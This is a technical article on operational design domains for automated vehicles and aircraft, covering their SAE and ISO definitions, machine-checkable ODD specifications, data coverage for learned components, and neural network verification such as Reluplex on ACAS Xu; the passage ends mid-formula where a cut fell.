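# Operational design domains for learned systems: specifying them, verifying them, and confidence in behaviour within them

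## What an operational design domain is, and what confidence within it means

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which an automated system is designed to work. The term comes from driving automation, and engineers now also use it for ships, trains and farm robots. For example, a driverless car's ODD might be dry city streets in daylight. Motorways would be outside it, and so would the same streets at night or in the rain. The car's makers claim something about how it behaves within its ODD, but little or nothing about how it behaves outside it.

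The usual definition of an ODD comes from J3016, the driving automation vocabulary published by SAE International, an association of automotive and aerospace engineers. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (Shakeri, 2024) quotes it as the "operating conditions under which a given driving automation system", or a single feature of one, "is specifically designed to function". The definition gives examples, including restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and traffic or road features that must be present or absent. J3016 also sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. The car in the example is at level 4, which the newest edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), describes as automated driving under defined conditions, with no need for human driving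 to mitigate risk. Only a level 5 system would have an unlimited ODD.

The J3016 phrase "designed to function" describes what the makers intend. Looser definitions describe what the vehicle achieves, such as Shakeri's description of the ODD as the region in which a vehicle can safely operate. If the ODD were by definition the place where the car is safe, no crash could count against a claim of safety inside it, because the crash would only show that the boundary was somewhere else. Under the J3016 wording, the makers first declare a domain, and evidence then has to show that the car behaves acceptably there.

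### Where the idea came from

Aircraft designers had a similar idea long before anyone automated a car. A flight envelope is the set of combinations of airspeed, altitude and load factor (the ratio of lift to weight, which rises in a tight turn) within which an aircraft can fly without stalling or overstressing its structure. Pilots and flight computers keep the aircraft inside it. It is hard to establish whether J3016 drew on the flight envelope. The reference list of the 2016 edition contains no aviation document, so it is safer to call the envelope a precedent than a source.

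The operating conditions for a road are harder to define and check than a flight envelope. An envelope has a few continuous dimensions, instruments measure each of them directly, and engineers can calculate much of its boundary from aerodynamics and structural strength. Conditions such as "dry", "urban" and "daylight" are less precisely defined, and a car has to work out from its sensors whether they hold.

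The first edition of J3016, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to On-Road Motor Vehicle Automated Driving* (2014), uses "driving mode" rather than ODD, describing a system that performs the driving task "during a given driving mode or trip". A driving mode is a type of driving, such as merging onto an expressway or crawling through a traffic jam. SAE's summary sheet of the 2014 levels, *Automated driving*, also defines each level's limits by driving modes. The second edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2016), gives the ODD its own entry, with a note that it is now the preferred term for many uses of "driving mode". Some later accounts credit the 2014 edition with the definition, but this evidence mostly points to September 2016.

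The 2016 entry gives the example of a system that works only within a particular military base, only under 25 mph, or only in daylight. It still lists driving modes among the conditions. By June 2018 the definition had the wording that Shakeri quotes, according to the source note in *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from BSI, the British standards body. The change widened the idea from the kind of driving to the conditions around the car.

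### Domain, conditions and service area

An ODD is specific to one system. Shakeri points out that it changes whenever the sensors or the design change, so two cars that look alike may have different ODDs, and a single car may have one for city driving and another for parking itself.

The operational domain is the set of conditions that the system actually meets where its operator deploys it, whether or not anyone designed it for them. In the running example, it includes the city's rain and the cyclist who rides the wrong way down a one-way street. Shakeri uses the term more broadly, for any surroundings in which vehicles travel, and so can treat every ODD as a subset of the operational domain. For a single deployed car, whether the ODD matches the operational domain is a question of fact. The ODD may include kinds of street that the city doesn't have, and the city may have conditions that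 the ODD excludes. Authors often use the two terms interchangeably. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) uses "operational domain" where J3016 would use "ODD".

Current conditions are narrower than either, because they are the values that hold at one time and place. For example, at 16:40 on a November day, the road at a particular junction is dry and the light is fading. In Shakeri's formal treatment, each attribute of the surroundings, such as road type or the presence of a pedestrian, takes a value at a time $t$ and a position $(x, y)$. The car is inside its ODD when those values satisfy every statement in the written description. The ODD stays fixed as current conditions change, so the car can leave it and re-enter it.

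A service area is a region on a map. ISO and SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), which is J3016 published under a joint number, gives the example of a level 4 ride-hailing vehicle that serves customers inside a "geo-fenced area of operation". Geography is only one dimension of an ODD, so if it starts to rain, the example car can leave its ODD without moving, even in the middle of its service area.

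### What changes when the behaviour is learned

An engineer who writes a braking rule by hand, such as "brake if the obstacle is nearer than the stopping distance", can tell what it does by reading it. She can then compare it with a specification, which is a statement of required behaviour precise enough to check actual behaviour against. A learned component is one whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules, such as the neural network that finds pedestrians in the example car's camera images.

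Nobody writes down for that network what a pedestrian looks like. The designer collects images $x_1, \dots, x_N$, has people mark the correct answer $y_i$ on each, and chooses a loss function $\ell$, which gives a number for how wrong an answer is. Training then adjusts the network's internal parameters $\theta$ so as to make the average loss small:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

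Here $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the network's output for image $x_i$. The designer writes the training objective and picks the examples. The training procedure determines the rest, including how the network responds to images that nobody collected. Conditions such as dry roads and daylight enter the formula only through the choice of images in the sum.

The National Academies conclude that the data specify a learned component, and that this specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect every combination of camera image and laser scanner reading. Safety then depends on the assumption that an input between two training examples will get a response between their two labels. Some learning methods have trouble meeting this smoothness assumption. The network may also have learned the wrong regularity. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that relied heavily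 on snow in the background. Using snow as a clue evidently lowered the average loss, and training to minimise that loss favours any clue that lowers it.

This kind of problem often appears through distribution shift, a difference between the data a component was trained or tested on and the data it encounters in use. The National Academies give three causes. The training data may not cover the whole ODD. The designers may have trained on simulations, which differ from real streets, often because recordings of rare and dangerous events are hard to get. Or the mix of cases may change, as when a hospital that treats mostly veterans or rural patients adopts an imaging system trained on a university hospital's patients. Training tends to lower average error by allowing higher error on rare cases, and in the new hospital those cases are no longer rare.

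Each of these causes can arise while the system is within its ODD. Suppose the designers of the example car gathered all their images in summer. A dry street under a low December sun would meet every condition in the ODD but look unlike the images in the training set. A learned component therefore has two boundaries, one set by the written description and one implied by the training data, and they may not match.

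### The parts of a safety claim

In *Defining the operating environment*, guidance for the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, Hawkins asks the developer of a road vehicle to show that the vehicle operates safely within the defined conditions and detects when they no longer hold. The developer should also show that the vehicle then reaches a safe state, either by handing control to a human driver or by reaching a minimal risk condition.

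A minimal risk condition is the stable, stopped or otherwise safer state that a system enters when it cannot continue. The 2021 ISO and SAE document requires the vehicle to be stopped, whereas the 2016 edition of J3016 required only a condition that reduces the risk of a crash. The vehicle may stop in its lane or pull over to the shoulder. At level 3, the car prompts a human to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds while it waits, but at level 4 the automated system must be able to reach the minimal risk condition without a human.

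Hawkins's three demands fit into one sum. At any moment the car is inside its ODD, or outside with the exit detected, or outside with the exit undetected. These cases exclude one another and leave nothing out, so the probability of harm in an hour of driving is

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(I)\,P(\text{harm} \mid I) + P(D)\,P(\text{harm} \mid D) + P(U)\,P(\text{harm} \mid U)$$

where $I$ stands for inside, $D$ for outside and detected, and $U$ for outside and undetected. Each product is the share of hours that the car spends in a case, multiplied by the chance of harm in such an hour. The figures in the table are invented to show the arithmetic and describe no real vehicle.

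| Case (invented figures) | Hours out of a million | Harmful events per million hours of this case | Expected harmful events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the ODD | 980,000 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Outside, exit detected | 19,000 | 5 | 0.095 |
| Outside, exit undetected | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.00 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | | 2.075 |

The car spends one hour in a thousand outside its ODD without detecting it, and those hours contribute almost half of the harm. Halving the rate of harm inside the ODD would reduce the total to about 1.59. Catching nine in ten of the missed exits, which would move 900 hours up a row, would reduce it to about 1.18. With other numbers, halving the rate inside the ODD could easily help more, and a developer who knows only that rate can't tell which change would reduce harm more.

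Harm after a detected exit is not zero either, since a car that notices the rain still has to drive through it to reach the kerb. The ISO and SAE document allows for this: a system may operate temporarily outside its ODD while it performs the fallback. Missed exits are hard to rule out because the detector may itself be a learned component. The National Academies describe a car that uses satellite positioning to tell where it is and computer vision to check for fog, and any errors of the vision system become errors about the boundary. (A false alarm, where the car stops although conditions are fine, belongs to the first row of the table. It costs service, and a car stopped in a live lane can do harm of its own.)

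The shares of hours depend on the operational domain as much as on the car. The same vehicle with the same ODD will have a different total in a desert city than in a city where it rains every other day. Hawkins recommends restricting the conditions further when the developer cannot demonstrate sufficient safety within them, but this remedy has a similar limit. Excluding drizzle from the ODD moves the drizzly hours from the first row to the other two. This makes nobody safer unless the operator keeps the car off the road on drizzly days or the car detects the drizzle and stops.

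The sum also requires every situation to be either inside or outside the domain. Dusk falls gradually, so someone has to choose a threshold, such as a light reading, and conditions just on either side of it will be about equally dangerous.

### Formal and informal confidence

Evidence for the terms in the sum can be formal or informal. Formal confidence rests on proof from stated assumptions. It comes from formal verification, which proves mathematically that a model of the system meets a specification for every input in a stated set. Informal confidence rests on tests, experience and judgement. Formal confidence isn't necessarily stronger. Suppose someone proves that the example car's network gives the same answer for every image whose pixel values differ from those of a particular photograph by less than a small amount. The proof covers infinitely many images, which no test could. But it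 doesn't show whether the original answer was right, or whether an image of the same street at dusk falls within that small amount. Ten thousand hours of uneventful driving cover dusk if the car drove at dusk, but they establish nothing with certainty about the next hour.

The National Academies consider formal methods too restrictive and too hard to scale for large vision networks, and conclude that verification has to rely on testing. Advocates of proof object that only a proof covers inputs that no tester thought of. Those who trust testing and operating records reply that these measure the actual car in the city where it drives, whereas a proof concerns a model of it. Advocates of monitoring would rather add a runtime monitor, a device that checks during operation whether the conditions and the behaviour are still within bounds, so that less depends on the learned component being right.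 Others favour a safety case, a structured argument that shows how each piece of evidence, whatever its kind, supports the claim that the system is acceptably safe for a given use and environment.

Much of the disagreement is about whether anyone can specify the desired behaviour at all, since nobody has a formal definition of "there is a pedestrian in this image". People also disagree about whether a network works throughout the domain its designers wrote down or only in the parts that resemble its training data. Driverless taxis have made it a practical question whether a system can stay within its domain in service, for example when the domain excludes rain and it starts raining mid-trip. General-purpose models accept almost any text or image from almost anyone, so it is unclear whether they have an operational design domain at all.

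## Writing the domain down so that it can be checked

"Dry city streets in daylight" is too vague for a computer to check. Two engineers could reasonably disagree about whether a street that is still damp an hour after a shower counts as dry. Many engineers and standards bodies believe developers can solve this by writing the ODD as a list of measurable attributes with permitted values. A program can then compare the list with current conditions, search it for contradictions and identify missing tests. A city council could also put such a list in a tender for a driverless bus service, and bidders could compare it line by line with what their vehicles can handle.

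### A tree of attributes

ISO 34503 (*Road Vehicles*, 2023) arranges the attributes in a tree with three main branches. Scenery elements are things that stay in one place, such as lanes, junctions and signs. A drawbridge counts as scenery because it stays where it is, even though it opens and closes. Environmental conditions include weather, airborne particles, light and connectivity. Dynamic elements are the things that move, namely other road users and the vehicle itself.

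Each branch divides further. Rainfall, for example, comes under weather, which comes under environmental conditions. A developer can stop at any level, but naming an attribute includes everything below it. If the makers of the example car wrote "rainfall" with no qualification, they would be claiming that it can drive through a cloudburst. If it can handle only light rain, they have to go down a level and specify a limit, such as less than 2.5 mm an hour. Similarly, listing a geo-fenced area includes everything inside it that the developer doesn't explicitly exclude.

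Attributes can also depend on one another. ISO gives the example of a vehicle that may drive at up to 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain. A limit can include a duration, such as no more than two minutes of heavy rain. The developer has to give an objective measurement for every attribute she uses, and she can add attributes that the tree lacks.

The tree draws on an earlier British taxonomy, PAS 1883, from 2020. BSI (2025) has since rewritten PAS 1883 as a guide to the ISO standard, with more examples and more explanation of the grammar of ODD statements. ISO 34503 lacks a file format that different companies' software can exchange. ASAM (2025), an association that writes standards for vehicle development and testing, released one in April 2025 as OpenODD 1.0.0. It defines a common data model and several ways of storing it, including spreadsheets and YAML, a plain-text format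 of indented names and values. Software can translate an ODD from one format to another. OpenODD can also describe current conditions, or those at a planned deployment site, in the same terms as the ODD, which makes it much easier for a program to compare the conditions with the ODD.

ISO 34503 does not cover requirements for monitoring the attributes that define an ODD. It explains why a vehicle needs to compare current conditions with its ODD and anticipate an exit in good time, but it doesn't specify, for example, how accurately or quickly the vehicle must measure rainfall.

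### From a list to logic

Suppose the makers of the example car now want to allow light rain at low speed. Their new ODD might have six conditions, with these invented numbers:

1. The road is a local street or a distributor road, which links local streets to larger roads.
2. The car drives at 50 km/h or less.
3. Less than 2.5 mm of rain falls per hour.
4. The light is at least 1,000 lux.
5. If it is raining, the car drives at 30 km/h or less.
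6. The road surface is neither snow-covered nor flooded.

Rafie, Schindler and Rausch (2025), in *VeriODD*, present a tool that translates lists like this into logic. In the style of their own example, the six conditions would look like this in YAML:

```
supported_conditions:
  INCLUDE_AND:
    road_type:
      - local
      - distributor
    speed: <= 50 km/h
    rainfall: < 2.5 mm/h
    light: >= 1000 lux

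too_fast_for_rain:
  INCLUDE_AND:
    rainfall: > 0 mm/h
    speed: > 30 km/h

bad_surface:
  INCLUDE_AND:
    surface:
      - snow_covered
      - flooded

car_conditions:
  INCLUDE_AND:
    - supported_conditions
  EXCLUDE_OR:
    - too_fast_for_rain
    - bad_surface
```

In the file, condition 5 now excludes rain combined with a speed above 30 km/h, which is equivalent to requiring 30 km/h or less whenever it rains.

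VeriODD then parses the text into a tree, goes through the tree and writes each block as a formula. With $v$ for speed, $r$ for rainfall and $L$ for light, the four blocks become

$$
\begin{aligned}
S &= (\text{road} = \text{local} \,\lor\, \text{road} = \text{distributor}) \land v \le 50 \land r < 2.5 \land L \ge 1000 \\
W &= r > 0 \,\land\, v > 30 \\
B &= \text{surface} = \text{snow-covered} \,\lor\, \text{surface} = \text{flooded} \\
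\text{ODD} &= S \land \lnot W \land \lnot B
\end{aligned}
$$

where $\land$ means "and", $\lor$ means "or" and $\lnot$ means "not". The tool can write these formulas in a form for people to review and in SMT-LIB, a standard input language for programs called SMT solvers. An SMT solver looks for values that make a set of formulas true together. It returns "satisfiable" if it finds some and "unsatisfiable" if it can prove that there are none. VeriODD uses a solver called Z3.

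To test whether the car is inside its ODD, the user supplies a second file with the current conditions, and VeriODD turns each condition into an equation. Suppose the car is on a local street at 40 km/h, with 1 mm of rain an hour, 5,000 lux of light and a wet surface. Every reading is within its own limit, so $S$ is true. But $W$ is also true, because it is raining and the car is going faster than 30 km/h. This makes the ODD formula false, and the solver returns "unsatisfiable", so the car is outside its ODD. If the car slows to 30 km/h, $W$ becomes false and the solver returns "satisfiable".

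Rafie and colleagues give the example of a parking assistant that accepts spaces longer than 12 m on a curve, unless the surface has puddles or snow and the space is also on the shoulder or partly in the car's lane. For a 13 m space on a snowy shoulder, the solver returns "unsatisfiable". When the user asserts only the block of supported conditions, the solver returns "satisfiable", so the exclusion must have caused the first result.

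To look for contradictions, the user leaves out the current conditions and checks whether any set of values satisfies the ODD. If someone pastes in a line from a motorway ODD that requires at least 60 km/h, the solver returns "unsatisfiable", because no speed is both at least 60 and at most 50. Partial conflicts are harder to catch, because the whole list passes if even one set of values satisfies it. If someone adds a rule that the car must drive at 40 km/h or more on distributor roads, the car can never use those roads in the rain, but the ODD is still satisfiable on a dry day. To find this conflict, the user has to query the solver specifically about rain on distributor roads. The solver also won't detect a wrong number that leaves the list consistent. If an engineer types 25 mm instead of 2.5 mm, the list is still consistent, but the ODD now includes downpours.

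The tool's evaluation included 145 tests that compared its translations with the expected output. In timing runs with up to 5,000 sets of current conditions, running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of sets, even for an ODD with 1,000 variables. This is decent evidence that computation isn't the main obstacle to checking a written ODD, though it doesn't show whether the car measures the rain correctly.

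Another approach is to catch mistakes while the developer is still writing. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) does this with Pkl, a language Apple developed for software configuration files. A template gives each attribute a type and, where useful, a permitted range and a default value. If the template caps lane speed limits at 30 and a developer enters 31, Pkl rejects the ODD with an error message. Pkl checks the values a developer has entered, whereas a solver searches all the combinations an ODD allows. Defaults save work, but a developer who forgets an attribute may get the default without noticing. The paper's template has no default for the direction of travel, so the developer has to choose left or right. Skoglund and colleagues acknowledge that Pkl needs other tools to manage versions, and that entries must be translated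 carefully to keep their meaning consistent with the ISO taxonomy.

### How aviation divides the data

Aircraft engineers first specify all the foreseeable conditions in which the whole aircraft should operate, then allocate a portion of them to each subsystem. They call the specification for the whole aircraft its "operational domain" and each allocated portion an ODD. Operational domain here means the specified conditions, not the conditions the aircraft actually meets. In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) extend the allocation to the learned model itself, which may have a smaller ODD than the component that contains it.

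Their example is a learned component for use during takeoff. Its ODD covers speeds from Mach 0 to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above. There is too little data on takeoffs from below sea level to train a model, so the model's own ODD begins at 0 feet. The component around it has to prevent the model from being used for those takeoffs. Kaakai and colleagues sort the data such a model could encounter into categories by where each point falls.

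| Category | Meaning | Example for the model (Mach number, altitude) |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Inside the ODD and correct | 0.225, 14,000 ft |
| Edge case | Exactly one parameter at its limit | 0.1, 0 ft |
| Feasible corner case | Several parameters at their limits, inside the ODD | 0.4, 0 ft |
| Infeasible corner case | Several parameters at their limits, outside the ODD | 0, 15,000 ft (no runway is that high) |
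| Outlier | Outside the ODD | 0.4, −1,300 ft |
| Inlier | Outside in reality, but inside because of a data error | 0.35, 20,000 ft, recorded as 2,000 ft |
| Novelty | Inside only because the ODD lacks a parameter | 0.3, 14,000 ft, with air temperature missing from the ODD |

Novelty is the most troublesome category. Suppose a model receives only Mach number and altitude. Mach number is the ratio of an aircraft's speed to the local speed of sound, and sound travels faster in warm air, so the same airspeed gives a lower Mach number on a hot day. The model has no input showing that the air is warmer than in its training data, and it may produce a response that suits a different situation. Kaakai and colleagues warn that monitoring may not detect such data, because if it could, the designers would already have had the relevant feature to put in the ODD. The low December sun that the example car's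 designers never photographed could cause the same problem, since none of the six conditions covers the angle of the sun.

An ODD can also be too narrow. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 on takeoff, so unless the designers meant to exclude them, the ODD should have gone up to about Mach 0.5.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for learning assurance, which covers the data and the training process as well as the finished system. In a paper for other aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes this as evidence that a system performs its function safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain". Developers also have to show how they collected, selected and labelled their data, and how well the data represent that domain. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues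 (2026) read the current guidelines as requiring developers to demonstrate complete coverage of the ODD, with no critical gaps. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner (2026) writes that developers still face the challenge of working out what the ODD should be and of tracing the ODD of a learned component back to the assumptions about the whole system.

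Much of this framework is still in draft. EASA published the second issue of its guidance, a concept paper, in March 2024 and a proposed third issue on 3 June 2026. Its first rule proposal, NPA 2025-07 of 10 November 2025, contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to add these specifications to the rules for particular parts of aviation.

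A joint committee of SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, is writing an industry standard for learned components, numbered ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE. The data categories above came from that work. The committee's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication, but EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published that month, still lists the standard as under development.

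### Deriving a domain from data

Experts usually write an ODD early in a project, before anyone has much data. They can often give a sensible range for each attribute, but describing how the attributes depend on one another is much harder, especially when weather is involved. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) proposes deriving the ODD from recordings instead.

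In their method, each recorded condition $x_i$ is a list of numbers, such as speed and altitude, and becomes the centre of a bell-shaped function called a kernel:

$$\alpha_i(x) = \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(x - x_i)^\top \Sigma_i^{-1} (x - x_i)\right)$$

The function equals 1 at the recording and falls towards 0 with distance, and the matrix $\Sigma_i$ controls how quickly it falls in each dimension. A second formula combines all $N$ kernels into a single score:

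$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N} \big(1 - \alpha_i(x)\big)$$

If one recording gives a new condition a score of 0.6, another gives it 0.5 and the rest give it scores near 0, the combined score is about $1 - 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8$. The condition counts as inside the ODD if its score reaches a threshold. To set this threshold, the developer holds back some of the recordings and chooses how large a share of similar conditions she can accept wrongly excluding, such as 10%. If she also has examples of conditions that are definitely outside, the method narrows the most influential kernels until the score of each example is below a fixed limit.

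Christensen and colleagues tested the method on two experimental aircraft collision-avoidance systems, one for vertical and one for horizontal manoeuvres. The correct domain was already known for both, so they could compare the derived domain with the correct one. The recall figures in the table use the threshold for a 10% exclusion rate.

| Measure | Vertical system | Horizontal system |
|---|---|---|
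| Recorded conditions | 622,110 | 385,925 |
| Share of test points inside the known domain | 0.789 | 0.738 |
| Precision: share of admitted points that belong | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |
| Recall: share of points that belong and were admitted | 0.592 | 0.461 |

The derived domains included very little that didn't belong, but they missed about 41% of the test points that belonged in the vertical system's domain and 54% of those in the horizontal system's. This is compatible with a 10% exclusion rate because that rate applies to new conditions that resemble the recordings, and the recordings contained no data from large parts of the known domain.

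A simpler method draws a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that encloses every recording. To compare the two methods, Christensen and colleagues cut a region out of the vertical system's domain. The convex hull wrongly counted 54.7% of the test points in that region as inside the domain. The kernel method wrongly counted 4.2%, or 0.55% when it was given examples from the region marked as outside the domain.

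As Christensen and colleagues acknowledge, the result reflects where the data are dense, not where operation is safe. If the example car's recordings included hundreds of near misses on icy bridges, its derived ODD would include icy bridges. Deriving the domain from the training data instead of declaring it first also risks circularity, because the training data then cover the domain almost by construction. A derived domain is probably more useful as a check on a written one, since any disagreement between them points either to conditions with no data or to conditions that nobody thought to write down.

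### Tracing data to the written domain

Rabe's *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs* starts from the written ODD and works towards the data. It models the ODD as a set of scenarios, each combining the vehicle's possible movements, those of the vehicles around it and a description of the surroundings. Logical constraints remove combinations that make no sense, such as a car crossing a motorway at right angles. A mapping then links each scenario to the recordings that show it.

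With this mapping, a developer can check whether every scenario has some data, whether each has enough, and whether the dataset is biased towards some of them. She can also remove recordings from the training set if they fit no scenario, since they are outside the ODD, and identify scenarios with no recordings, which her team needs to film. A count of recordings can't by itself show how often each condition occurs in service.

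This is a plan for a doctoral thesis, and Rabe has yet to report how well it works on public driving datasets such as KITTI and nuScenes. It also depends on labels, because a developer can trace an image to "less than 2.5 mm of rain an hour" only if someone measured or estimated the rainfall when the camera took it. Older datasets may not include that information.

### Counting the combinations

Complete coverage can't mean testing every combination of conditions. An ODD with 20 attributes, each of which can take five values, has $5^{20}$ combinations, or about 95 trillion. A simulator that tested one combination every second would need about three million years to test them all.

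A common compromise is pairwise coverage, which requires every pair of values from two different attributes to occur together in at least one test. There are 190 ways to choose two attributes out of 20, and each choice gives 25 pairs of values, so there are only

$$\binom{20}{2} \times 5^2 = 190 \times 25 = 4{,}750$$

pairs to cover. Each test fixes all 20 attributes and so covers 190 pairs at once. No set of fewer than 25 tests can cover them all, but even a set several times that size would be easy to run.

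Pairwise coverage can miss any failure that needs three or more values together. Suppose the example car overlooks cyclists only when the road is wet and the sun is low. One test has a wet road and a low sun but no cyclist, another has a cyclist and a low sun on a dry road, and a third has a cyclist on a wet road under cloud. Together they cover all three pairs, and the car passes every test. Any three attributes have 125 combinations of values, so a set of 50 tests can include at most 40% of them. Testers can require three-way coverage instead, which raises the total to cover from 4,750 pairs to 142,500 triples, but these tests can still miss failures that need four or more values.

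Another problem for learned components is that the attributes don't fully determine the input. Two photographs can agree on all 20 attributes and still differ in the cyclist's clothes, the shop signs and the shadows, so the network might find the cyclist in one and miss her in the other. One successful test is therefore fairly weak evidence that the network handles a combination of values, even if the tests together cover every pair of values.

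### Conditions that no list contains

Critics of this approach object that open environments contain conditions that no taxonomy lists. A car may meet a mattress in the road, or a lorry carrying a load of traffic lights. ISO accepts that in practice no ODD definition will cover everything in the place where a vehicle operates. A solver can check only the attributes that someone has included in the definition.

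The usual reply is that the list needs to cover only what affects safety. Developers can leave out the colour of people's front doors because it doesn't affect a car's stopping distance. They don't have to list mattresses either if the ODD has a broader attribute, such as stationary objects above a certain height. ISO 34503 allows developers to add attributes as they find they need them, and calls for fallback manoeuvres when a vehicle leaves its ODD.

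Developers can also decide how to treat anything the list leaves out. In a restrictive definition, only the listed conditions are inside the ODD, while in a permissive one, everything is inside unless it is explicitly excluded. A restrictive definition is more cautious, but it helps only when the new condition is an unlisted value of a listed attribute. If the permitted surfaces are "dry" and "wet", a road covered in sand is outside. But if no attribute covers the angle of the sun, a low sun can't put the car outside the ODD under either kind of definition.

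The reply is more convincing for hand-written rules, because an engineer can see which conditions each rule depends on. With a learned component, nobody knows in advance which features of the surroundings will affect the output. Few people would have thought to list background snow, the clue for telling bears from dogs in the National Academies' example. Even the colour of a front door could matter if a network fails to detect a pedestrian in a red coat standing in front of a red door.

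Developers therefore have to learn partly by experience which parameters belong on the list. Kaakai and colleagues expect missing parameters to be found during testing, validation or service, after which the designers redefine the ODD. A solver can check each version of the list precisely, but the version used by the first vehicles in service may still lack an important parameter.

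## The case for mathematical proof

Nobody can test every combination of conditions in an ODD, but a single proof can cover infinitely many cases. For example, an engineer can prove that a braking rule works at every speed from 0 to 50 km/h. Advocates of formal verification consider this the decisive difference between proof and testing, because tests sample the domain and can miss a small region where the system fails.

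Suppose a network gives a dangerous output for one in ten million of the inputs in its domain. Running 1.5 million independent random tests would miss the fault about 86% of the time. If the network makes ten decisions a second in service, on inputs distributed like those in the tests, it will give a dangerous output about once every twelve days. An attempt to prove the network safe over the whole domain could not succeed while the fault was there, and a failed attempt often reveals the input that causes it.

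### What a verifier proves

A neural-network verifier is a program that takes a network $f$, a set of inputs $X$ and a set of acceptable outputs $Y$, and tries to prove that

$$\text{for every } x \in X, \quad f(x) \in Y$$

Here $X$ is the domain and $Y$ is the specification. Most verifiers look for a counterexample, an input in $X$ whose output is outside $Y$. If the verifier shows that none exists, the property holds for all of $X$.

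For example, suppose the car has a tiny network that decides how much to slow down when the car drifts from the centre of its lane. The input $x$ is the drift in metres, from $-1$ on the left to $1$ on the right. The output $y$ is the reduction in speed in metres per second. The network has two neurons of a very common kind, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0:

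$$h_1 = \max(0, x), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, -x), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2$$

The specification is that $y$ never exceeds 1.5, because harder braking might surprise the driver behind.

The simplest method is to push the whole interval of inputs through the network at once. If $x$ lies between $-1$ and $1$, then $h_1$ and $h_2$ each lie between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the specification, because the method treats the two neurons as if they could both reach 1 for the same input. In fact, $h_1$ reaches 1 only at $x = 1$ and $h_2$ only at $x = -1$.

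Splitting the problem into cases tightens the bound. If $x$ is between 0 and 1, then $h_2$ is 0 and $y$ is between 0 and 1. If $x$ is between $-1$ and 0, then $h_1$ is 0 and $y$ is again between 0 and 1. The two cases cover every input, so $y$ never exceeds 1 and the specification holds.

A verifier can also keep track of how each neuron depends on $x$. Over the whole interval, $h_1$ never rises above the straight line $(x+1)/2$, and $h_2$ never rises above $(1-x)/2$. When the verifier adds these two bounds, the $x$ terms cancel:

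$$y \le \frac{x+1}{2} + \frac{1-x}{2} = 1$$

This proves the specification without any splitting. In larger networks the straight-line bounds are loose as well, so the best verifiers combine them with case splits. Splitting can take a lot of computation, because every ReLU whose input might have either sign doubles the number of cases. A network with 300 such neurons can have up to $2^{300}$ cases, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$.

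### Proofs about collision avoidance

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its early design looked up advice in a table of more than 2 GB, a lot of memory for certified avionics. Engineers tried replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that together need less than 3 MB. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers. Its five inputs are the other aircraft's distance, direction and relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible pieces of advice: clear of conflict, weak left turn, weak right turn, strong left turn and strong right turn.

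Earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued in *Reluplex* that this was not enough for a network, because faulty outputs could lie between the tested points. Their verifier adapts the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear inequalities. It lets neurons temporarily break the ReLU rule while it looks for a counterexample, repairs the violations one by one, and splits a neuron into cases only after five repairs have failed to settle it. Splitting about 10% of the neurons was often enough to eliminate the rest from the problem.

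In a preliminary comparison, Reluplex solved all eight simple properties, while Z3, the solver that VeriODD uses to check written ODDs, solved none within four hours. Katz and colleagues then turned to ten properties that mattered for the aircraft.

| Property | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit when the other aircraft is distant and much slower | 45 | Proved for 41, ran out of time on 4 |
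| "Clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advice in similar conditions | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 |
| The network never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead (two properties) | 42 each | Proved for all |
| Consistent advice in a particular region (six properties) | 1 each | Proved 4, counterexample to 1, ran out of time on 1 |

The counterexample in the last row confirmed a discrepancy between the network and the lookup table that engineers had already noticed in simulation, and they planned to retrain the network. For the 35 counterexamples in the second row, the fault lay in the property. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so they may continue to advise a turn when the other aircraft is already far away, and the team decided that this was acceptable. A verifier can't solve the separate problem of where such properties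 should come from.

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check, because anyone can run the network on it. Finding one can be as hard as 3-SAT, a famous problem that asks whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can compute a clause:

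$$1 - \max\big(0,\; 1 - (q_1 + q_2 + q_3)\big)$$

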